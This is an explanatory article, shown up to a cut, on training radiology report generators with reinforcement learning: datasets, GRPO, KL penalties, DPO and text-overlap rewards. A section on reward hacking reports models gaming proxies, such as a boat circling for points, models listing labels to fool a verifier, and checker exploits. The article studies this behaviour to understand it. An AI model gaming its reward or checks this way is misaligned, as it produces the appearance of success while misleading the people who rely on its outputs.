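# Reinforcement learning with clinical rewards for radiology report generation, and how models exploit weak rewards

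## Radiology reports, the models that write them, and what a reward is

A radiology report describes what an X-ray or scan shows and what it probably means. It is written by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images. Research on radiology report generation aims to have software draft the report from the image, mainly to reduce radiologists' workload. In the United States, the use of non-invasive imaging among Medicare enrolees rose by 85% between 2003 and 2016, while the number of practising radiologists grew by 13%, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026). Most of the research is on chest X-rays because most of the public data is.

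Current systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. Developers first train them to imitate radiologists' reports and then, increasingly, use reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes several reports for one image, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a proxy for clinical correctness, which no program can measure directly. If the proxy is poor, training can raise scores without improving the reports.

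### What a chest X-ray report contains

The most important sections of a radiology report are Comparison, Findings and Impression. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck et al., 2024) defines Comparison as a list of the earlier examinations the radiologist consulted, Findings as the detailed observations, and Impression as a summary and interpretation of them. Other sections cover the patient's history and the imaging technique. Radiologists use these headings inconsistently. Nearly all of the 187,711 reports in the CheXpert Plus dataset have an Impression, but only 47,328 have a separate Findings section.

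*Show, Describe and Conclude* (Jing, Wang and Xing, 2020) includes a typical short report. Its Findings describe an enlarged, globular heart and a mild partial collapse at the base of both lungs. They rule out a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a large pleural effusion (fluid in the same space) and any acute bone abnormality. The Impression lists the enlarged heart and two possible causes, fluid around the heart or a disease of the heart muscle.

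The Comparison section matters because radiologists routinely compare a new image with the previous one, and much of what they write describes change, such as a pneumonia that has improved or an effusion that is new. A model that receives only the current image has no basis for such statements.

Most sentences in a report are routine negatives. According to Jing and colleagues, there are usually 4 to 12 times as many normal sentences as abnormal ones. *Addressing Data Bias Problems for Chest X-ray Image Report Generation* (Harzig, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists how often distinct sentences appeared in a public collection of reports from Indiana. "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" appeared 947 times and "the lungs are clear" 698 times. Of the 8,022 distinct sentences, 6,290 appeared fewer than three times, and abnormal sentences often appeared only once.

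Negative findings are clinically useful because they show the referring doctor that the radiologist looked. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 77.8% of 144 clinicians wanted every organ system addressed, normal or not. Practice varies, though. Only three of the six national guidelines compared in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* recommend reporting normal findings. The Spanish reports in *PadChest-GR* (2024) reverse the American pattern, averaging 2.27 positive and 0.52 negative findings per abnormal study.

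Most sentences in radiology reports describe normal findings, yet only 10% of the images in CheXpert Plus carry the label "No Finding". 52% show a support device such as a tube or line, and 39% show a pleural effusion. Individual serious findings are rare, with fractures and lung lesions each appearing in about 4% of images. A typical report therefore contains a few sentences that could change a patient's treatment and many more that recur almost word for word from patient to patient.

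### The public datasets

Four American collections of chest X-rays with reports supply most of the training and test data. The figures below come from *Ran Score* (2026) for MIMIC-CXR, Chambon and colleagues for CheXpert Plus, Jing and colleagues for IU-Xray, and *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) for the newest collection.

| Dataset | Origin | Studies with a report | Images |
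|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 227,835 | 377,110 |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford | 187,711 | 223,228 |
| IU-Xray | Indiana Network for Patient Care | 3,955 | 7,470 |
| ReXGradient-160K | 79 sites in three US health systems | 160,000 | 273,004 |

MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus cover about 65,000 patients each, and ReXGradient-160K covers about 109,000. Their reporting styles differ considerably. A Findings section averages 102 tokens (words or fragments of words) in CheXpert Plus and 32 in ReXGradient-160K, although the two counts may split words differently. A model that imitates one collection picks up its phrasing, and *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models often do much worse on reports from institutions they have not seen.

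### How a model turns an image into a report

A vision-language model for this task usually has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and converts them into lists of numbers. A connector translates those numbers into the form that a language model accepts for words. The language model then writes the report one token at a time, choosing each token based on the image and the text so far. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats a model called CheXagent as representative. CheXagent's developers first adapted a general language model to medical text, then trained the encoder to match X-rays with their reports, then trained the connector while holding the other two parts fixed, and finally tuned the whole model on specific tasks, including report writing.

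The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and its objective is simple. In the notation of *Automated Radiology Report Generation Based on Topic-Keyword Semantic Guidance* (2025), the probability of a report $Y$ given an image $I$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

$$p(Y \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, I)$$

Training adjusts the model to lower the average negative log-probability of the tokens that the radiologist actually wrote, $y_t^*$:

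$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t^* \mid y_1^*, \dots, y_{t-1}^*, I)$$

Every token has the same weight, $1/T$. If six of a report's 60 tokens describe a fracture, they supply a tenth of the terms in the sum, and the rest come from wording that hardly varies between patients. Changing "no pneumothorax" to "small pneumothorax" reverses the meaning, but only one token changes.

When the image features leave a finding in doubt, a model minimises its loss by matching its probabilities to how often radiologists reported that finding in cases that look similar to it. If they reported it 4% of the time, the normal sentence is by far the most likely continuation, and a model that writes the most likely continuation will omit the finding in nearly every such case. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report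 Generation*, describe the result as fluent text that reproduces common sentence structures and tends to omit infrequent but important findings such as tumours and fractures.

Experiments on older and newer systems support this. Harzig and colleagues tracked one of their models during training with BLEU, which scores the word sequences a report shares with the radiologist's. At one early point the model wrote the same paragraph for every validation image, yet its BLEU score was higher than at a much later point, when its reports varied more. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four published models on chest CT. The one with the highest text overlap detected none of the rarest quarter of findings, and the best of the four detected under 9%. A system that classified the findings before writing them up detected 63%, with lower overlap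 scores. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, since the better system also had a separate detector and a different language model. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also blame small datasets and weak 3D image features, both of which are less of a problem for X-rays.

*SURE-Med* (2025) addresses this within supervised training by giving more weight to sentences that mention rare diseases, with a minimum weight so that common sentences still count. Reweighting doesn't fix another limit of imitation, which is that the training data contain only reports to copy and no examples marked as wrong. Hein and colleagues cite an experiment on general text in which supervised training on good answers also raised the probability of bad ones. Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes, so it can lower the probability of bad reports as well as raise the probability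 of good ones.

### Rewards, proxies and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given an image, it samples reports. A scoring procedure gives each sampled report a number, called the reward, and training tries to raise it. The reward can measure more than wording shared with a reference report. For example, it could count correctly named diseases, so that missing a fracture lowers the reward far more than a clumsy phrase does.

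Ideally, the reward would be clinical correctness as judged by a careful radiologist, but radiologists cannot grade the very large number of samples used in training. Developers therefore use a proxy reward, a computable score that tends to rise with clinical correctness. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy score in ways that do not improve clinical correctness, or that reduce it.

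OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Their program instead found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race.

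Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in how much harm they require. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over all stochastic policies (those that choose at random among actions), two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Useful proxies are therefore nearly always hackable in principle, and the practical question is how far a given training run makes the proxy and the true reward diverge. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, in which a proxy is a score that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some starting policy, and hacking means that the optimised policy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. For report generation, the natural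 starting policy is the model after SFT. Under this stricter test, a run that raises the score without changing the quality of the reports wastes effort but does not count as hacking.

The classic measurement of the effect is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgement is expensive, so they let a large reward model, a network that scores text as people would, play the part of the human and called its score the gold reward. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models as proxies, then optimised language models against the proxies and watched both scores. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

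$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. Proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores and less of this overoptimisation.

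The set-up was synthetic, and its proxies were neural networks trained on preferences, so the formula may not carry over to a score that compares a report with a reference. The general shape has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A rising reward curve is therefore not evidence of improvement, and someone has to measure quality by other means to find where it starts to fall.

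### Rewards that a program can check

One way to avoid the problems with learned rewards is to check answers directly where possible. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the usual training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which compares an answer with a stored solution or tests whether a response followed a precise instruction. Earlier work had done this only for mathematics.

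*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach famous. It required the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare that answer with the solution, and it ran generated programs against test cases. Training with these rewards and GRPO, an algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same question, raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper left neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because policies had exploited them in large-scale training. For the same reason, a later stage used rewards learned from preferences only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

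Even these checkers make mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of them. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one. They conclude that whether the policy can learn to trigger a checker's errors matters more for training than how often the checker errs. In one experiment, a model trained with reversed rewards for 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

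A checker can also be precise but test the wrong thing. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, set puzzles that called for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but their checker tested only whether each train received the right label. Models trained with verifiable rewards began listing each train's label instead of giving a rule.

Radiology reports do not fit this scheme well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) separates questions that a rule can check, questions with a free-form reference answer, and questions with no definite answer, and it uses a rule-based reward only for the first kind. A radiology report belongs to the second kind, because there is a stored text to compare it with, but many other texts would be just as correct. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) describes radiologists who list every normal structure and others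 who omit most of them, so a long report and a short report on the same image can both be right.

Omissions in the reference report are also ambiguous, because radiologists often leave normal findings unstated. *SemEnrich* (2026), a method that fills in these findings, added sentences to 58.8% of MIMIC-CXR reports, most often to say that the heart was of normal size. If a model correctly mentions a normal heart and the reference doesn't, the model's report loses overlap with the reference despite making no error. The reference is also an imperfect record of the image. Chambon and colleagues compared disease labels extracted from reports with labels that radiologists assigned from the images alone, and the best F1 score (which combines missed and false labels, with 1 as perfect) was only 0.44. Against labels that radiologists assigned from the report text, it was 0.93.

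A program can check a boxed numerical answer by comparing it with the correct one. Which parts of a radiology report, if any, can it check the same way?

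## Running the training, step by step

The loop of sampling, scoring and updating is much the same whatever score the developers choose. Many recent systems run it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train RadVLM-GRPO, a system for chest X-rays, and published enough detail to follow a run in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*.

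### The starting model

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of reports the policy already writes at least occasionally, so it needs a reasonable starting point. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) warn in *REVA-PO* that training from a poor initial policy can reinforce random errors instead of clinical insight. Gundersen and colleagues began with Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They ran SFT for two passes over more than a million image-text pairs, which covered report writing, disease classification, locating findings and conversation. They then started reinforcement learning from the resulting model, RadVLM.

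That stage lasted 300 steps. At each step the policy received 512 images, each with an instruction to write a report, and produced eight reports per image. This makes 4,096 reports per step and about 1.2 million over the run.

### Sampling, scoring and comparing

The policy chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so the eight reports on one image differ. One may mention a small effusion that another omits. The reward program then scores each report against the reference report. RadVLM-GRPO used RadCliQ, a combination of text and clinical metrics in which lower is better, and reversed its sign to make a reward. One component of RadCliQ could score only one report at a time, so the team ran 32 copies in parallel to keep scoring from delaying training.

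GRPO next converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each report did than the others on the same image. For a group of $G$ reports with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of report $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four reports earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation is 0.218, so their advantages are about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61. Training will make the last report more probable and the other three less probable, the first one most of all. The two middle reports become less probable even though their rewards are positive, because those rewards are below the group's mean.

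A report's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.43 produce the same four advantages as 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences to the same size as large ones. If the four reports are clinically equivalent and the scorer gives one a slightly higher reward for its phrasing, that difference changes the policy as strongly as a missed pneumothorax would.

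### The clipped update

With the advantages in hand, training adjusts the model to maximise the GRPO objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

$$C_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

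The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with those parameters.
- $q$ is the prompt, here an image and an instruction. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the reports sampled for them.
- $o_i$ is the $i$-th report in the group, $n_i$ its length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ its $t$-th token and $o_{i,<t}$ the tokens before that.
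- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it wrote the samples.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time.
- $\varepsilon$ sets how far that ratio can move before the objective stops rewarding the change. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range.
- $C_{i,t}$ is the part of the objective that depends on the reward, $D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty for one token, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

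The formula uses a ratio because one batch of samples is usually used for several updates, and after the first update the policy differs from the one that generated the samples. Suppose a token in the best report has an advantage of +1.61 and had a probability of 0.30 when it was sampled. If an update raises the probability to 0.33, the ratio is 1.1 and the token contributes 1.77 to the sum. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its contribution stops growing once the probability reaches 0.36, so it no longer provides a gradient to raise the probability further on this batch. If an update instead lowers the probability to 0.15, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so the token still provides a gradient to raise the probability again.

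GRPO's clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, it was −0.39, because some updates were so large that they wrecked the policy.

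A symmetric clip restricts rare words more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for mathematical reasoning, points out that a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to certainty, but one with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012. In DAPO's early runs, the samples for some questions became nearly identical. To fix this, DAPO raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2, and RadVLM-GRPO uses the same values. A report generator's low-probability tokens include the names of uncommon findings, but the higher limit only lets a word at 4% rise to 5.1% instead of 4.8% on one batch.

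Dividing by $n_i$ also gives every report the same total weight, so each token in a 100-token report counts half as much as each token in a 50-token one. *DAPO* reports that this weighting punished long, repetitive answers too little per token and made answers grow longer. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group instead, and Guo and colleagues adopted this method for X-ray reports.

### The KL penalty

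Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but many small moves can add up over 300 steps. The KL penalty limits the total distance. It compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT and has nothing to do with the radiologist's reference report. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

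where both probabilities are for the token $o_{i,t}$ in its context. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, the estimate is 0.19. If it has cut the probability to a tenth, the estimate is 6.7. Guo and colleagues picture the reference model as an anchor and the penalty as an elastic string, which pulls harder as the policy moves away.

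Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the string. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. They also show what the weight $\beta$ does in the plain version of the problem, where the aim is to maximise average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. The best possible policy is

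$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a report and $r$ its reward. Compare the reports that earned 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, this policy favours the better one 1.8 times as strongly as the reference model did. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 400 times as strongly. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the numbers do not carry over exactly, but a small $\beta$ clearly leaves the reward in charge.

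RadVLM-GRPO set $\beta$ to 0.01, against 0.04 in DeepSeekMath. At 0.01, cutting a token's probability to a tenth of its reference value adds a penalty of 0.067, which is small beside an advantage of 1.61. The learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and the short run may have restrained the policy as much as the penalty did. *DAPO* drops the penalty altogether, on the grounds that long mathematical reasoning takes the policy far from its starting point anyway. But its reward checks the final answer, and a report's score is a looser proxy, so a report-writing policy has more reason to stay where the score is known to work. A fixed penalty also holds back useful changes, so Guo and colleagues vary it from report to report and periodically update the reference policy.

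### When every report scores the same

If all four reports in the example had scored 0.4, every advantage would be zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Only the KL penalty remains, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The computing time used to write and score the reports is wasted.

Ties are most likely when the reward takes few values. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that all $G$ samples agree as

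$$P = p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

where $p$ is the policy's chance of success on that prompt. With eight samples, $P$ is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 43% when $p$ is 0.9 and 92% when $p$ is 0.99. Training makes the problem worse, since success rates on easy cases climb towards 1. The loss and accuracy curves can look stable all the while, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, so developers have to count tied groups directly.

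The same arithmetic applies to rare findings. If an image shows a fracture and the policy mentions it in only 4% of its reports, there is a 72% chance that none of eight sampled reports will mention it. The group then contains no evidence that mentioning the fracture gets a higher reward, whichever reward function is used.

DEER, a framework from Lu and colleagues, rewards agreement between disease labels. A classifier called CheXbert marks 14 labels in both the sampled report and the reference report, and the reward is the F1 score between the two sets. Lu and colleagues found that groups of eight reports had only 2.6 different rewards on average, and in 35.5% of groups every report scored the same. Finer-grained scores tie much less often. Hein and colleagues sampled four reports per image and found complete ties in 1.6% of cases with GREEN, in which a language model counts matched findings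 and errors, and in 0.04% with BERTScore, which compares the numerical representations of words. Although they used a different model, their smaller groups should have tied more often, so the choice of reward probably explains most of the gap. But a reward that never ties isn't necessarily more informative, because GRPO amplifies meaningless differences too.

One remedy is to discard tied groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. In *DAPO*, adding this step raised the score on a competition mathematics test from 42 to 50, the largest gain among its later changes. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), the filter removes hard prompts along with easy ones, so the policy trains mostly on prompts of middling difficulty. Its method instead draws more samples for hard prompts. In the fracture example, 32 samples would cut the chance of missing the finding altogether from 72% to 27%, but would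 require four times as much sampling. Other methods keep the tied groups and get a training signal from another source. One method described in *EP-GRPO* (2026) calculates advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token.

DEER avoids many ties by choosing images before training begins. For each image, the SFT model writes ten reports, and CheXbert labels them. The standard deviation for a label such as effusion is zero if all ten reports agree and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if five of them mention it. The image's diversity score is the sum of these standard deviations across the labels, and training draws more heavily on images with high scores. This suits GRPO because the update is strongest where outcomes vary most, as *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows. The selection requires no reference reports. With a selected fifth of the data, the share of tied groups fell from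 35.5% to 16.9%, and the average number of different rewards rose to 3.6.

The published formula makes an image's chance of selection proportional to $1/\log(r+1)$, where $r$ is its rank by diversity. Beyond the top ranks, this chance falls only slowly. Among the roughly 270,000 items in the MIMIC-CXR training set, the one at rank 1,000 is only 1.8 times as likely to be drawn as the last, so the formula alone hardly explains such a large fall in ties.

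The evidence that much of the data is redundant is stronger than the evidence that DEER improves accuracy. Plain GRPO reached an F1 of 0.507 with all the training data and 0.502 with a fifth of it, while DEER's complete method reached 0.516 with either amount. The selection can also overlook consistent errors. If the model omits a fracture in all ten reports, that label adds nothing to the diversity score, so the method favours images on which the model's reports vary over those on which it is consistently wrong.

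### Giving diagnostic words more credit

GRPO gives every token in a report the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this follows from the objective, in which $A_i$ depends on the report and not on the position within it. In the worked example, "the heart size is normal" receives the same +1.61 as the sentence responsible for the report's high score. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in report generation, where one score covers many separate findings.

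Lu and colleagues multiply the advantage by a weight for each token:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i \cdot w_{i,t}$$

They tried two ways of setting the weight. The simpler one, TF-IDF, is a standard text-search formula that raises the weight of words that are frequent in one report and uncommon in the rest of the group, so phrases that appear in every report gain little. The other measures how strongly each token of the sampled report influences CheXbert's confidence in the diseases that the reference report mentions. This influence, $s_{i,t}$, is the size of the gradient of CheXbert's output with respect to the token's numerical representation. The weight is $1 + s_{i,t}$, so ordinary connecting words stay near 1 while words such as "effusion" rise above it.

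To test whether the weights pick out the right words, Lu and colleagues hid the 10% of tokens with the highest weights in 10,000 sampled reports and ran CheXbert again. Hiding the tokens chosen by the gradient method changed 32.7% of diagnoses, compared with 25.6% for tokens chosen by TF-IDF and 16.4% for tokens chosen at random. The test is partly circular, since CheXbert supplied both the weights and the diagnoses. It confirms that the method finds the words CheXbert relies on, which may not be the words a doctor would rely on.

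With all the data, weighting raised F1 modestly, from 0.507 with plain GRPO to 0.511 with TF-IDF weights and 0.516 with gradient weights. The gain from SFT to reinforcement learning was far larger, since the SFT model scored 0.385. CheXbert's labels were used for both the reward and the F1 score, so these gains do not show that the reports improved by any independent measure.

The weights scale a token's credit but don't change its sign. If the report that scored 0.2 correctly names an effusion but gets everything else wrong, the correct word still receives the report's advantage of −1.15, which a weight of 1.5 turns into −1.72. Over many groups this error should partly cancel, because reports that name the effusion will score better on average than reports that don't. Correcting it within a single group would require a separate score for each finding.

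### Self-critical training, PPO and DPO

GRPO is one of several ways to turn scores into updates. They differ mainly in what they compare a report's score with.

| Method | Reports written during training | Comparison for a report's score | Additional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critical training | One sampled and one greedy per image | Score of the greedy report | None |
| PPO | At least one per image | Prediction of a value model | Value model, reference model |
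| GRPO | A group per image | Average score of the group | Reference model |
| DPO | None, pairs prepared beforehand | The other report in the pair | Reference model |

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that dominated early work on report generation. The model writes one report by sampling and another greedily, always taking the most probable token. The advantage is the sampled report's score minus the greedy report's score. If the sampled report scores 0.4 and the greedy one 0.5, the update makes the sampled report less probable. Subtracting the greedy score as a baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. On a standard captioning benchmark, the method raised the best published score on CIDEr, a text-overlap metric, from 104.9 to 114.7.

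Every reinforcement-learning system for report generation in the survey *Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2022) used self-critical training. The method remained competitive into 2024, when Nicolson, Liu and colleagues used it to take several first places in a shared task on report generation, described in *e-Health CSIRO at RRG24*. They added a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over more words, to stop it from settling on common phrases. Self-critical training takes little compute and improves the greedy output that users will see. Its weakness, according to Guo and colleagues, is that using a single sample per image leads to noisy updates and little exploration.

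PPO replaces the greedy report with a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. Its predictions can differ from token to token, so in principle PPO can assign credit within a report, which GRPO does not attempt. But the value model is typically as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only score comes at the end of the text. *DeepSeekMath* gives these two problems as the reason for GRPO. GRPO saves the memory a value model would use but generates more samples, with 64 answers per question in DeepSeekMath and eight reports per image in RadVLM-GRPO.

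Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty so that the reward appears as a function of the policy's own probabilities. This leaves an ordinary loss over pairs of texts:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

$$h(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

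Here $y_w$ is the preferred text, $y_l$ the rejected one, $h$ the reward implied by the policy's probabilities, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred text's probability relative to the rejected one's, and pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have the most influence.

The preferences don't have to come from people. Hein and colleagues had their model write four reports per image, scored them automatically and kept the best and the worst as a pair. The steps that need the most computing, generating and scoring the reports, happen once before training, and the rest resembles SFT. This makes DPO attractive to groups with little computing power. But DPO discards information. In the worked example, it would keep the reports that scored 0.8 and 0.2, drop the two in the middle and ignore the size of the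 gap. Because the pairs come from the starting model, habits that the policy picks up during training are never scored. GRPO scores the current policy's reports at every step, so it can correct new errors, but it can also lead the policy to exploit the reward in new ways.

### What supervised pretraining and written reasoning add

Gundersen and colleagues ran the same GRPO procedure on RadVLM and on the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, which had not gone through their supervised stage on chest X-rays. They also trained versions of both that write out their reasoning before the report. The table gives results on MIMIC-CXR test reports. GREEN was not part of the reward. Micro F1 pools all of CheXbert's label decisions, while macro F1 averages over the 14 labels, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

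| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 35.3 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-VL with GRPO | 47.4 | 22.3 | 25.8 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-VL with reasoning and GRPO | 44.4 | 22.4 | 24.7 | 1.12 |
| RadVLM (SFT only) | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 1.14 |
| RadVLM with GRPO | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 0.86 |
| RadVLM with reasoning and GRPO | 56.3 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 0.87 |

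Supervised pretraining mattered a great deal, and the best results came from combining it with GRPO. With GRPO alone, the general model outperformed the SFT-only RadVLM on RadCliQ, the score it was trained on, but did worse on GREEN and both F1 scores. Its macro F1 rose by only 1.9 points while its micro F1 rose by 12.1, which suggests that it improved mostly on common labels. GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce when a model almost never names a rare finding, whereas SFT teaches the model to name it. The comparison is uneven, however, because SFT made two passes over more than a million examples and GRPO processed about 154,000 images.

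Written reasoning added little to RadVLM's performance. To teach the model to reason, the team gave a much larger model the image and the correct report, asked it to write a systematic analysis like a radiologist's, and fine-tuned RadVLM on about 28,000 examples, most of them for writing reports or locating findings. During GRPO, the reward depended only on the final report. The reasoning version learned more slowly but finished within a point of the direct version on every metric. Its limit was 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 1,024, so it took more computation to reach similar quality.

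This is evidence against one method of reasoning and may not extend to others. The example analyses came from a model that had been given the correct report, so they may have justified a conclusion without showing how to reach it from the image. In preliminary runs, examples written without access to the correct report led to even lower rewards. Gundersen and colleagues also suggest that reasoning in text alone may help little when the difficulty is in seeing, and that models might need to zoom in on the image or look at it again. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards the reasoning itself, by checking the regions that the model marks on the image and the findings it describes in each.

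## Rewards from text overlap and text similarity

The simplest way to score a sampled report is to compare its text with that of the reference report, without using the image. BLEU, ROUGE-L and GLEU count shared words and phrases. BERTScore and the newer set-distance rewards compare numerical representations of the text, so a paraphrase can also raise the score.

### BLEU, ROUGE-L and GLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced their metric to evaluate machine translation. BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Its precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

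$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(a_g, b_g)}{\sum_g a_g}$$

Here $a_g$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the candidate and $b_g$ the number of times it occurs in the reference. Taking the minimum, known as clipping, stops a candidate from earning credit by repeating a phrase, as the same team explains in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002). The full score is

$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\big(1, e^{1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N},$$

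where $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference in words. The first factor is the brevity penalty. Without it, a candidate could score well by containing only a few safe phrases. Long candidates need no such penalty because their extra words already lower the precision.

BLEU correlated closely with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations, at 0.96 for bilingual judges and 0.99 for judges who knew only English. However, BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for every sample. On a single short text, BLEU is zero whenever any of its n-gram precisions is zero.

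For this reason, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used a variant called GLEU as its reward. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. If $M$ n-grams match, and the candidate and reference contain $C$ and $R$ n-grams in total, then

$$\text{GLEU} = \frac{M}{\max(C, R)}.$$

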